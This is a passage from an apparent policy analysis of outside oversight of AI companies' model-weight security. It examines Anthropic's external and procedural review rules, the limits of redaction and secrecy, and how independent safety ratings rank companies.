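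Anthropic reportedly considered the research threshold met in November 2026, so the first condition now seems to apply. If the next Risk Report withheld the facts needed to judge whether security was near SL4, there would be a strong case for a mandatory review. In its summary of company plans, Anthropic promises external review at this threshold without mentioning redactions. But according to a footnote, the summary does not add to the commitments elsewhere in the policy, so the narrower rule probably applies.

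The rules on independence are fairly strict. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone who works there. The Trust must approve the choice of organisation. Reviewers see the report without redactions, except where the law or the protection of Anthropic's legal rights requires them, and they may publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

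For weight security, however, the review has three weaknesses:

- Anthropic requires reviewers to be experts in testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, not in computer security. It may assign sections to different specialists, so it could choose a security expert for that part, but it doesn't have to.
- Reviewers assess a written report. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions, but it does not promise to let them inspect its systems or try to steal the weights.
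- The review may come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, which normally happens after the chief executive has approved it. It then asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes to move the review earlier.

The procedural review is narrower. Anthropic says it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the Risk Report discussed security without assessing how good that security was. The policy also doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result. The review could still catch a missed deadline or an employee complaint that nobody investigated.

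### How much secrecy is justified

In the automated research case, full disclosure could be dangerous. If a company announced that a model capable of automating AI research had only SL3 protection and would stay at that level for a year, foreign intelligence services would learn what to steal and how long they had. The companies with the weakest security therefore have the most to fear from honest disclosure, for both legitimate and self-serving reasons.

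The case for secrecy is strongest for details an attacker could use directly, such as unfixed flaws, network layouts, the names of people with access, and the amount of outgoing data that triggers an alarm. It is much weaker for the class of attacker a company plans for, the date of its last simulated attack, and flaws it has already fixed.

Anthropic does not treat its list of reasons for redaction as complete. Of the listed reasons, intellectual property deserves the most scrutiny when it is used to withhold facts about security, because a company can usually say how well it protects a model without revealing how the model was built. An outside reviewer who has read the unredacted report can judge whether a redaction protects the public or only the company.

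Confidential review therefore solves part of the problem. The public still has to trust the reviewers, but that is easier than trusting a company to assess itself.

### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch have all rated AI companies' safety practices. Ratings save readers from comparing long policies, but a company's rank on weight security depends heavily on what the rater gives credit for. A rater who gave most credit for required controls would probably put OpenAI ahead of Google and Anthropic. One who looked for named attackers would prefer Google, and one who valued disclosure would prefer Anthropic. None of these rankings would show whose weights are hardest to steal, because raters without inside access can score only what companies publish or choose to tell them.

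A careful reading can still expose weaknesses in a policy. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on AI Lab Watch's blog, Stein-Perlman objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't mention a "level of assurance", meaning how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. He concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A rater could check whether each company's framework states a level of assurance without seeing confidential information.

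Ratings also go out of date quickly, since Anthropic, Meta and Google all published new versions of their frameworks between February and April 2026. A 2025 score for Anthropic would reflect a stopping rule that the company has since removed, so using ratings to compare companies requires checking which version each rating covers.
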